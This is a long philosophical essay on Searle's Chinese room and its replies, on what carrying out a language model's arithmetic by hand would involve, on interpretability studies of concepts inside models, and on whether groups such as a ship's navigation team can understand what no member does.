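Searle wrote little about what the people outside would ask. Cole points out that in a real conversation they might ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's. He may have had toast while the answer he hands out mentions rice porridge. His beliefs, memories and tastes have no effect on the answers, and his only trait that matters is diligence. Someone else could take over the job mid-conversation without anybody outside noticing.

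Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the operator, and that this someone's character depends on the program. Philosophers call this the *virtual mind reply*. Unlike the systems reply, it doesn't claim that the room understands. Similarly, a games console can run two characters, one clever and one stupid, that are both distinct from the console.

To show this more formally, Cole imagines a program that converses in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, the Korean answers express another, and each apparent speaker denies knowing the other's language. Call the Chinese speaker C, the Korean speaker K and the operator S. C and K can't both be S, because they would then be the same person, and they have incompatible memories and abilities. There is no more reason to identify S with C than with K, so S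 is neither. The same reasoning applies if S stands for the whole room.

Rapaport accepts the example but not the conclusion that the operator does not understand. He thinks the operator implements both speakers, which is different from being either of them. He compares running a program to acting a role, and one actor can play two roles without making them the same character.

*Searle's Inside Man*, a blog post, makes a similar case against relying on the operator's opinion. It gives the room one slot for English and another for Chinese. Someone who has just discussed a story about burgers with the room asks through the English slot whether whoever is reading the question knows what they have been discussing. The man answers for himself, without using the rules, that he doesn't. When the same question arrives in Chinese, he follows the rules and hands out symbols that mean "Of course I know".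 Searle in effect asks only in English. The man has handled every symbol, but he is as badly placed to judge whether the room understands the story as a reviewer would be to judge a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

The two slots show that the English and Chinese answers have different sources, but not that there are two minds. A program written to imitate conversation would produce "Of course I know" whether or not anyone understood the question, so the Chinese answer is no more reliable than the English one.

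Opponents of the virtual mind reply see no reason to suppose that a second mind exists. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who disagrees with Searle on other points, thinks the systems reply fails once the man memorises the rules, and he calls the later attempts to rescue it "ad hoc". His complaint has some force, because the rules explain every symbol the man writes down, so supposing a second mind appears to explain nothing more. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines a room as large as India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the steps would produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that had no effect on anybody's consciousness.

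But a scientist who could trace every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain might also explain each word the speaker said without mentioning understanding. Harnad's complaint would then apply to the speaker's mind too, unless there is a relevant difference between rules and nerves. Penrose believes there is one, partly because of Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, but some philosophers dispute this use of the theorems. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered the virtual mind reply. Still, that reply is only that any understanding in the room would not belong to the operator, which leaves open whether there is any.

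### A mill, a robot full of clerks and a nation on the telephone

Gottfried Leibniz raised a similar question about consciousness in 1714. He asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could explain perception, which is a much stronger claim than Searle's.

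Searle can't accept that conclusion, because he holds that the brain is a machine that understands. A visitor inside an enlarged brain would see chemicals crossing the gaps between nerve cells, but no understanding there either. Searle therefore has to explain why the view from inside is misleading in a brain but reliable in the room. He can say that everyone knows from their own case that brains produce understanding, while nobody knows this about programs. That reply is reasonable, but it no longer depends on what the operator experiences.

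In a talk in 1974, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot controlled by offices full of people connected by telephone lines. The offices carry out whatever functions are enough for pain according to a theory of the mind. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain, though the clerks may feel none. Davis was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, whatever material plays that role. His example is a harder test for functionalists than Searle's, because many people who would readily say that a large organisation knows Chinese would hesitate to say that it is in pain.

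In Block's version, published in 1978, everyone in China has a list of telephone numbers. When someone's phone rings, she calls the numbers on her list, and nobody has to say anything. The calls reproduce the pattern in which neurons activate one another when a person is in pain. The example involves no symbols or rule book, so a functionalist can't reply that it works only against programs like Schank's.

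Searle later imagined a gym full of English speakers who do the work of the units in an artificial neural network. He said that nobody in the gym speaks Chinese and that the gym as a whole couldn't learn any. Copeland finds two mistaken inferences here, one from the individual people to the whole gym and another from the gym to the network it simulates. Searle himself had warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. If a simulation can lack what the original has, the network could understand Chinese even if the gym doesn't.

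Cole reverses all these examples by supposing that each of his own neurons is conscious. A neuron feels its neighbours douse it with chemicals, then fires and squirts chemicals at other neurons. If somebody told it that this activity added up to understanding English, it would wrongly find the idea absurd. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, Cole would understand English and not Chinese.

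A neuron's disbelief is thus no evidence that Cole doesn't understand, although the neuron is sincere and knows its own job perfectly. The same may be true of Searle's operator, Davis's clerks and Block's telephone callers. Cole's example makes it much less appealing to infer from "the operator does not understand" that "nothing does", because it describes a whole that understands although its parts do not. It does not show that the room is like a brain in any other respect.

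The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland give another reason to question intuition. They imagine a person who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that a man who looks up rules by hand may likewise be too slow for anyone to recognise the result as understanding. Physicists could check the intuition about light against a well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of understanding. The comparison is therefore a reason to be less confident either that the room understands or that it doesn't.

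### Adding a body or copying a brain

Defenders of the *robot reply* concede that the original room doesn't understand Chinese. They think the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them with the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or have heard about hamburgers from people who have. A computer in a robot with cameras, microphones and arms could learn words much as a child does. In the decades around Searle's paper, many philosophers came to hold that a word's meaning depends partly on its causal connections with things outside the speaker's head, which gives the reply independent support.

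Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from its camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to process and still doesn't know what any of them mean. He adds that anyone who makes the robot reply has given up the claim he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is by itself enough for understanding.

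He is right that it gives up that claim. But his new example has the same weakness as the old one, because it describes what the man knows, not what the robot knows. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might mention an old friend, while the man, asked the same question in English by phone, might mention only the walls of his room.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related objection in 1980. He argued that symbols connected to the world through a little man in the robot's head may have the wrong kind of connection, but it doesn't follow that every other kind would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Harnad holds that words need a connection with the senses, but that a robot that had one might still lack the feeling of understanding.

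Harnad's position brings out a disagreement that runs through the whole debate, over whether understanding requires conscious experience. By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as one about consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this. If understanding does require conscious experience, no amount of skill with words and objects can prove that a robot understands. If it requires only the ability to use words correctly, connect them with things and explain them, a good enough robot would understand, and what it felt like to be that robot would be a separate question. Both sides can appeal to ordinary usage. People say that a dog understands "walk" without first settling what it is like to be a dog, but they are reluctant to say that a calculator understands addition.

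Searle's critics also proposed a program that copies every nerve impulse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the program with a huge set of water pipes, laid out like the speaker's neurons, and has the man open and close the valves. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because copying the pattern of a brain doesn't copy its causal powers.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* tests this with a man called Otto, whose neurons fail one after another. Surgeons replace each with a tiny device that Searle unknowingly controls from his room. Each device sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so Otto talks and acts exactly as before. If Otto no longer understands anything once Searle controls his whole brain, his understanding must have stopped or begun to fade at some point, yet he would never have complained of it. Searle can accept this.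 He thought that a being made of different stuff might understand, and that only research could show which materials have the right powers. But until somebody identifies those powers, his view gives no way to tell whether or when Otto would lose his understanding.

### People who pass on what an AI system writes

Recent essays have applied Searle's example to people who use AI systems. *Other Chinese Rooms* describes a "Reverse Chinese Room", in which an AI system produces instructions or text and a person follows the instructions or delivers the text without understanding them. Its examples include a doctor who adopts a program's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and an employee who sends a customer an AI-written reply without much thought. The essay suggests that in such cases nobody may understand what is going on, because the person assumes that the program understands what it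 is doing and, if Searle is right, it does not.

Searle's man carries out every step of the program himself, whereas the doctor only receives the result of a program that computers run. Her ignorance is therefore even weaker evidence about the program than his. If a person who collected a program's printouts couldn't understand Chinese, that wouldn't show that the program couldn't.

The doctor also knows far more about her work than Searle's man knows about his. He can't read the symbols, and he doesn't know the purpose of the procedure, the reason for any step or what anyone does with the answers. She can read the diagnosis, and she knows that it is meant to help a patient and roughly what will happen if she acts on it. She may lack only the reasons behind it. Someone who uses an AI system to write to a landlord in a language she can't read is closer to Searle's man, but even she knows what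 she wanted the letter to say. Workers on RentAHuman, by contrast, may not know what their tasks are for.

People who use AI systems can usually ask questions, check the output or refuse to pass it on. *Other Chinese Rooms* mentions lawyers whom courts punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Those lawyers could have looked up each case before filing. Searle's man can't check his answers this way, because his rules don't give the symbols' meanings. He could stop working, but he would have no reason to object to one answer more than another.

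Real operators also affect other people. Searle doesn't describe anyone who acts on the answers from his room, but a patient may take the drug the doctor prescribes. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* imagines the robot smashing up much of Tokyo while the man inside follows his rules, and concludes that he is not guilty of homicide because the acts are not his. That conclusion is plausible for a man who doesn't know he is inside a robot, but it doesn't excuse a doctor who knows that her signature will send a patient a prescription.

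One of Searle's conclusions does apply to these cases, namely that competent output doesn't show that the person who hands it over understands it. A teacher who receives an excellent essay can't tell from the essay alone whether the student could explain it, but she can find out by talking to the student without the AI system present. This is equivalent to posting a question to the room's operator through the English slot.

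People can also make the opposite mistake. *Other Chinese Rooms* describes a call-centre worker who understands a customer's problem and can think of a solution, but has to read from a script. The customer hears only mechanical replies and may decide that the worker is stupid.

The claim that nobody understands does not carry over to these cases. It depends on Searle's conclusion about programs, which his critics dispute, and more examples of puzzled doctors or careless lawyers would not support it. These people also don't have to stay ignorant. Searle's man could follow his rules for years without learning what any symbol means, as long as he never saw one used outside the room. But a doctor who doesn't understand a diagnosis can look up the disease, examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and may understand the next case without help.

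## Running a language model by hand

A language model is a program that continues a text, and its rules are arithmetic. A person could therefore carry them out with pencil and paper, as the man in Searle's Chinese room follows his rule book.

### From a sentence to the next token

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The operator splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a numbered list. For GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 50,257 entries, each with a row of 768 numbers. She copies out the row for each token and adds to it a second row that depends on the token's place in the text.

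She then takes the rows through twelve layers of arithmetic. In each layer, she first mixes numbers from earlier tokens' rows into later ones, a step called *attention*, so that the row for the last "the" depends on "cat" and "sat". Then she reworks each row separately. Almost all of this work is multiplying the numbers in a row by stored numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and adding up the products. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain that a row encodes little more than the identity of its token at the start, but yields a prediction of the next token by the last layer.

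To get that prediction, the operator gives every token in the list a score. If rows had only two numbers, the final row might be (2, −1). With weights of (3, 1), "mat" would score 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. With weights of (1, 4), "moon" would score 2 × 1 + (−1) × 4 = −2. She picks the token with the highest score, or draws one at random, favouring high scores. Then she adds it to the text and starts on the next one.

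If she reads English, she understands the question and will understand the answer, unlike Searle's man. But she doesn't know why any weight has its value, and she can't tell from the sheets of numbers that "mat" is coming until she works out the final scores.

### Seventy-nine years per token

For each token, she does about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so a token takes about 248 million operations. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that a well-trained person needs ten seconds per operation. At that speed, one token takes 2.48 billion seconds, or about 79 years without a break. This leaves out the extra work of comparing tokens during attention, which grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out the tokens of the question, which she has to take through the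 layers before she can begin the answer.

Dneprov's 1,400 delegates would need about three weeks to produce one token, even if they never slept and the work divided perfectly. It would take longer in practice, because nobody can start the second layer until the first is finished, and people would have to copy and carry the rows. The game in the story lasted four hours, long enough for less than 1 per cent of the work on one token.

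Larger models often use only some of their weights for each token. According to Mistral (2026), Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time.

| Model | Weights used per token | One person | 1,400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 79 years | 3 weeks |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 33,000 years | 24 years |

Ten seconds per operation is probably optimistic. De Prony's workers managed at most 1,000 operations a day, and at that rate one person would take about 680 years to produce a single GPT-2 token.

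### Weights that nobody wrote

People wrote the rule book in Searle's room, and he calls them "the programmers" in the version quoted in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020). Schank's team also wrote its programs by hand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the programs' output could rarely have surprised the people who wrote them.

The engineers who build a language model write the general procedure, including the number of layers and the order of the steps, but they don't choose the weights, which start as random numbers. A training program runs the model on existing text, compares its scores with the token that came next, and changes every weight slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* estimates that training GPT-3, a 2020 model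 with 175 billion parameters, by hand would take one person some 30 million times the age of the universe.

Zarubin's stadium left open whether people could create such a procedure without understanding it, and language models show that they can. Their engineers understand the training method, but nobody had to work out how the finished weights turn a question into an answer. Human understanding still contributed a great deal, because the people who wrote the training text mostly knew what they meant.

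Nobody writes a language model's learned weights as rules, so its answers cannot be explained as expressing the rule-writers' understanding. One can say this of the room if programmers who know Chinese write its rules, much as the stadium's translation depended on Zarubin's understanding.

How a model acquired its weights may also matter to theories of meaning. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state has real content only if it has the right history, such as natural selection or learning. On his view, most machines people build have at best an imitation of belief, but a machine that acquired its states by learning might have real beliefs. That leaves the question of whether adjusting weights to predict text is the right kind of learning.

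Searle's own argument doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with him about programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about neural networks, which include language models. But an operator can multiply by weights with as little understanding as she has when matching Chinese characters, so whatever her ignorance shows about a rule book, it also shows about a neural network.

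### Whether slowness matters

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that is too slow to work out what is changing around it may not survive. The hand calculation isn't intelligent by this standard, since the person who asked the question would probably die before the first token arrived. The computer scientist Ian Parberry made the related complaint that Searle ignores the time and resources that computation takes, although a room that took centuries to reply would never pass for a Chinese speaker. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) takes up Parberry's complaint.

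Tim Maudlin answers that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that discovering extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. If an engineer added a pause after every operation in a computer running GPT-2, the steps and the output would stay the same. If the computer understood anything before, it is hard to see why lengthening the pause from one second to ten would destroy that understanding.

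Dennett may be right that speed matters to practical intelligence, but it doesn't seem to matter to understanding. The Churchlands' example of the magnet in the dark room supports a milder objection, that people judge very slow or very large processes badly. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* calculates that Searle would need a few million lifetimes to hand out the first symbol of GPT-3's summary of an essay. A reader who feels sure that the room understands nothing is probably imagining a man with a few books, which is a poor guide to such a large calculation. But the amount of calculation isn't evidence of understanding, since a weather forecast also takes a vast amount of arithmetic.

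### A table of every conversation

How a process is organised may matter more than its size or speed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's. Block held that the machine would still have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies would be that of its programmers.

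If Block is right, two systems can behave identically although only one is intelligent, and the difference must lie in how they produce their behaviour. Searle also thinks that good answers are not enough, but he thinks the missing element is the brain's causal powers, while Block's example suggests looking at how the system processes information.

Nobody could build Block's table. If ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, a 100-token conversation could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. GPT-2 small has only 124 million numbers. It may reproduce some passages from its training text, but it can't work by looking up whole conversations.

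*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that Searle's rule book, though not the whole room, "must know". A Chinese speaker can add 7,823 and 4,567, or any other numbers a questioner chooses. Because the possible questions are infinite, the rule book can't just list the answers and needs a general method of addition.

The appeal to infinity doesn't apply to Block's table, which covers only conversations of limited length and so could include every sum short enough to ask. "Know" is also a strong word for containing a method, since even a pocket calculator contains a method for addition. Having a general method distinguishes a system from Block's table, but understanding seems to require something more.

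### The octopus on the telegraph cable

A fable in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) has strongly influenced the current dispute about language models. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

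Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they took to involve something outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The paper calls the field "deeply divided" over whether large language models understand.

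The fable's forecast of what models would fail to do has held up poorly. Current models can give sensible advice about bears, because their training text contains far more about bears than two islanders' messages would. But the fable's claim about meaning doesn't depend on that forecast, because adding more text is like enlarging a Chinese dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

Many models no longer learn from text alone, which weakens the comparison. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a separate 1.6-billion-parameter component for processing images. An operator would receive a photograph of a bear as more rows of numbers, just as Searle's man inside the robot receives the camera's output as symbols. People who accept the robot reply can still see images as a step towards meaning, while Searle's supporters can object that they only give the operator more numbers to process.

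Some current sceptics base their case on accountability rather than on anything missing inside the model. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker to account for. When a person talks with a language model, only the person can take on such a commitment. People decide whether the output is correct and bear the consequences of using it. This would still be true with more capable models, but forgetting it would do more harm.

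Fenoglio considers research by Jack Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal numbers and asked the model whether it detected them. The model sometimes reported the right concept, but unreliably. Fenoglio thinks even reliable reports would not matter, because no behaviour can show that a system occupies a position in a social practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

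He explains well why the person who sends a letter written by a model must answer for it, but he says less about understanding, which he treats as a secondary question. A toddler understands "hot" long before anyone holds her to her assertions, so someone can understand a word without being accountable for what she says.

### Finding the spider

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review such work and argue that it makes the view of models as mere imitators "increasingly untenable", but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They also find that models, unlike people, rely on many dissimilar mechanisms at once.

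Gurnee and colleagues have since looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to output particular words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to a row of numbers would change the scores of all possible tokens at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand sample texts. They can use these averages to translate any row into a ranked list of words.

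One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and let the calculation continue, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the delegates in the stadium were running the model, someone could make the same change on their sheets, and none of them would notice that the calculation had anything to do with animals.

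Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this, a swap produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same patterns also served more than one purpose, since replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

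Other tasks did not depend on these patterns. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at every position, over the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with a hidden step but barely changed on multiple-choice and reading questions.

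Anthropic says in its summary that Claude then "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong, because the model still did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The method finds only concepts that have a one-token name and doesn't show how they relate to one another, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists.

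Anthropic was studying its own models, but it also published comments from outsiders. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), from the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the patterns with the "global workspace", their theory of how the brain makes a thought available for speech and reasoning. They call the discovery a landmark, but warn against pressing the comparison with human minds too far, since the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

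### What such findings can settle

If Searle's argument is sound, none of this bears on whether the model understands, because it doesn't matter what a program computes. Someone doing the sums by hand would also produce the pattern for "spider" on their sheets, and Searle would say there is no more understanding there than in his room.

If the argument fails because an operator's ignorance shows nothing about the whole system or about a mind the program might create, the findings become relevant evidence. They show that some of the model's answers, unlike those in Block's table, depend on intermediate steps that the question requires. They also bear on part of understanding, which is getting the right answer when conditions change. For example, replacing the spider with an ant correctly changes the number of legs in the answer.

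The measurements alone still don't settle whether the model understands. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness or direct contact with the world could accept them all and deny that it does. Even someone who asks only for correct answers and good explanations would find the evidence mixed. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the answer. But people can't describe what their neurons do either when they add, so a better test may be whether the model can explain why the sum is right.

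## Whether a group can understand what no member understands

Defenders of the systems reply hold that Searle's room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man inside doesn't. Ordinary teams raise a similar question, which is easier to study because researchers can ask the members what they know.

### Fixing a ship's position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at a US Navy research laboratory, began to study the navigation team of a ship he calls the Palau. In *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), he treats the whole team as a system that computes. In this approach, called *distributed cognition*, researchers look for thinking in the work that people and their tools do together, as well as inside each head.

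Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how the team guides the ship through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people work out its position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an alidade, which shows each landmark's bearing (its direction, measured clockwise from north) on a scale linked to the gyrocompass. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws each bearing as a line on the chart with a kind of protractor. The three lines form a small triangle with the ship inside it. Two lines would give a position, but the third is a check, since a badly wrong bearing usually makes the triangle too big.

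The sailor at the alidade has to recognise a landmark from its name, read the scale at the right moment and report the number without talking over anyone. He doesn't need to read the chart, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmark. Senior members may understand everybody's job, which lets them watch over the juniors, but according to Bazerman nobody is aware of everything at once. Some people on a ship know far less about where it is going. On an earlier voyage Hutchins met a chief boiler technician who had spent 21 years on Navy ships and had never been on deck when one entered or left port.

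Hutchins concludes that a group can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from its members alone. He also argues that a person using a tool has very different abilities from the same person without it. Searle's man is an example, because he can answer Chinese questions only with his rule book. This does not by itself show that the man and the rule book together understand the questions.

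### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins was also observing the team when the Palau lost steam power on its way into San Diego harbour and the gyrocompass failed. Without a gyrocompass, an alidade gives only a landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow. To get the landmark's true bearing, someone has to add the heading from the magnetic compass, then correct for the ship's magnetism and for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the heading is 40°, the corrections are 2° and 14°, and the landmark is 100° to the right of the bow, its true bearing is 40 + 2 + 14 + 100 = 156°.

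A team can divide up this sum in several ways. If it does the whole sum separately for each of three landmarks, it does nine additions. If someone first adds the heading and the corrections to get 56°, and the team uses that figure for every landmark, it does only five.

Bazerman reports that the crew improvised new procedures, which soon became regular. A crew could start using the shorter method without anyone planning it, perhaps because the person with the corrections finds it easier to call out one number than three. Improving the method in this way is different from understanding why it works. Someone who understood it would know that it goes wrong if the ship turns between sightings, because the 56° is then out of date.

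The crew brought the Palau safely to anchor despite the loss of steam and the gyrocompass. Hutchins says nobody on the bridge could have done this alone, which is a claim about what the crew could do. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, treats such successes as some reason to credit groups with knowledge, and asks whether groups can also understand.

### Counting the members who understand

Boyd sets three minimum conditions for understanding why something is so. A person must have a representation of it and of the reasons for it, the representation must be accurate, and the person must *grasp* how the reasons support the conclusion. Many philosophers describe grasping as a set of abilities, such as explaining the matter in one's own words or drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

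On the *deflationary* view, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. A class of thirty understands photosynthesis if at least sixteen pupils do. The view is easy to apply and doesn't require a group mind.

Boyd's counterexample is a pair of historians, Celine and Tamika. Celine thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions, and Tamika thinks it fell because of corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian partly understands what happened. But they reject each other's explanations, and anyone who asked the pair would get two rival answers. Boyd concludes that the pair doesn't understand why Rome fell, although both members do to some degree.

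If he is right, a group can understand less than its members, but the example gives no reason to think a group can understand more.

### The problem of distributed grasping

Boyd nevertheless defends an *inflationary* view, on which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. He admits that this view faces a "problem of distributed grasping". Different people can each know one of the reasons for something, but grasping means connecting those reasons, and it is hard to see how a group can do that if nobody in it does.

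Boyd suggests that a group can grasp an explanation much as four friends can haul a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. The group must represent the conclusion and its reasons somewhere, and the members must rely on one another, each recognising that she is contributing to a shared goal she couldn't reach by herself. In a large laboratory, where people may know only their own team, the teams can rely on one another instead.

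Boyd applies this to two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists. At Dependable Autobody, the mechanics trust one another and pass each car along in order. At Dysfunctional Autobody, they distrust one another, work haphazardly and keep rechecking each other's repairs. Both shops usually repair the cars. But if a noise came from a combination of faulty brakes and bad alignment, the mechanics at Dependable could find the cause together and explain it to the owner, while those at Dysfunctional probably couldn't. Boyd concludes that Dependable as a group has an understanding that Dysfunctional lacks.

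One might object that the mechanics at Dependable only produce understanding, as a group of experts does when it explains something to a visitor. Boyd replies that somebody or something must then have that understanding, and no single mechanic understands the whole car. But there may be no single understanding of the whole car, only the brake specialist's understanding of brakes, the alignment specialist's understanding of alignment, and so on.

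The noise is a better example because explaining it takes both specialists. But they have to talk to each other to find the explanation, and by the time they can tell the owner why his car is noisy, at least one of them probably understands it. A convincing case would need an explanation that the group could give and adapt to new questions, but that was too long or too technical for any member to follow. Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, also argues that a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

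### A class, a planet and an exam

In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) defines understanding as having enough of the relevant abilities, which avoids the puzzle about grasping. He argues that people already judge understanding by what others can do, because nobody can inspect another person's private mental states. For a group to understand, treating the group as a single agent with beliefs, aims and methods must also be useful for explaining and predicting its behaviour.

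He tests this on imaginary groups that sit the same exam. In the Composite Class, experts and non-experts each add their own answers to one paper. Some answers are good, but the paper is too disjointed for anyone to predict its answers by treating it as the work of one mind. The Summative Class gives whatever answers most members agree on, and its paper is coherent. But an observer can predict it just as well by counting how many members favor each answer, so "the class thinks" is only shorthand for what most members think.

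On the Expert Planet, a larger version of Block's nation on the telephone, each inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet answers an exam as the expert would, and the inhabitants' own opinions about the exam do not directly affect its answers. Delarivière thinks the planet understands the subject.

He therefore requires a pattern in the group's behaviour that has no straightforward connection with what the members think. It is not enough for the group to reach an answer that no member believes. If one member says that 3 + 2 is 4, another says 6, and the group takes the average, it gets 5, but their two answers easily explain that result.

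Delarivière accepts that, under this condition, two groups could behave identically and only one of them count as an agent in its own right, because the other is easier to explain through its members. Oddly, a firm could then lose its understanding by simplifying its procedures, even if it kept giving the same answers. Delarivière doesn't claim that any existing group meets his conditions.

### Many agents and no group mind

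Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, uses an example much like Boyd's rope to reach a very different conclusion. Four people lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, but nobody supposes that a fifth, stronger agent lifted it. "We lifted the piano" means that the piano went up once and each of us helped to raise it.

Ludwig holds that "we solved the problem" works the same way. A group might assemble a radio even though no member knows all the steps. The members' separate skills and the way they prompt one another fully explain how they did it. If nobody has the whole solution in mind, it is spread among them, like a house design drawn on a separate sheet for each floor.

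Ludwig also denies that every useful result is the solution to a problem. People who walk across a campus lawn like short routes but also like following paths that others have worn. Under the right conditions, the paths they make come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings, which is hard to calculate. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone describe the walkers as solving this problem. Ludwig replies that nobody can solve a problem without representing it and trying to solve it, and the walkers only want to reach their buildings.

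Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind. He argues only that joint success doesn't show that it has one, and he seems right. Delarivière could reply that a wide enough range of abilities is understanding, whatever produces them. Ludwig would not accept this, because he thinks it matters how a system gets from a question to its answer. He cites Block's table of stored conversations, which gives good answers without intelligence.

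In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg (2025) say that individual scientists, not communities, understand a subject. People will still say that the medical community understands how a virus spreads, and Khalifa and Goldberg call such sentences useful loose talk, a position known as *fictionalism*. On their reading, people who say this convey that at least one member understands how the virus spreads, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in the way the community expects, usually in a peer-reviewed article. The community's help can be extensive. For example, one paragraph of a review article on hunger and aggression draws on twelve publications with 67 co-authors.

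Their reading differs from the deflationary view when only a few members understand. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the planets go round the sun, and most astronomers rejected it. If a majority must understand for the group to understand, the astronomical community did not understand planetary orbits that year. Khalifa and Goldberg think one can say that it did, provided one adds that few members could appreciate this. The sentence sounds strained, but they are proposing how people should talk rather than describing current usage.

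They limit their claim to whole scientific fields and take no position on smaller groups. If the same reading applies to ships and firms, it is never appropriate to say that a group understands something no member does.

### A stadium, a ship and a firm

A firm that sells garden furniture might ask an AI system to plan its next season. Following the plan, the buyer doubles the order of folding chairs, the warehouse manager moves the parasols next to the loading bay, and the drivers start at five in the morning. Profits rise, but nobody at the firm can say why the plan worked.

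The table applies each view to this firm, the navigation team, and the delegates in Dneprov's stadium. Khalifa and Goldberg do not discuss these groups, so the table extends their reading to them.

| View | Do the delegates understand the sentence? | Does the team understand how it finds the ship's position? | Does the firm understand why the plan worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary | No | If most members do | No |
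| Boyd | No | Yes | No |
| Delarivière | No | Perhaps | No |
| Ludwig | No sign of a group mind | No sign of a group mind | No sign of a group mind |
| Khalifa and Goldberg | No | Yes, loosely speaking | No |

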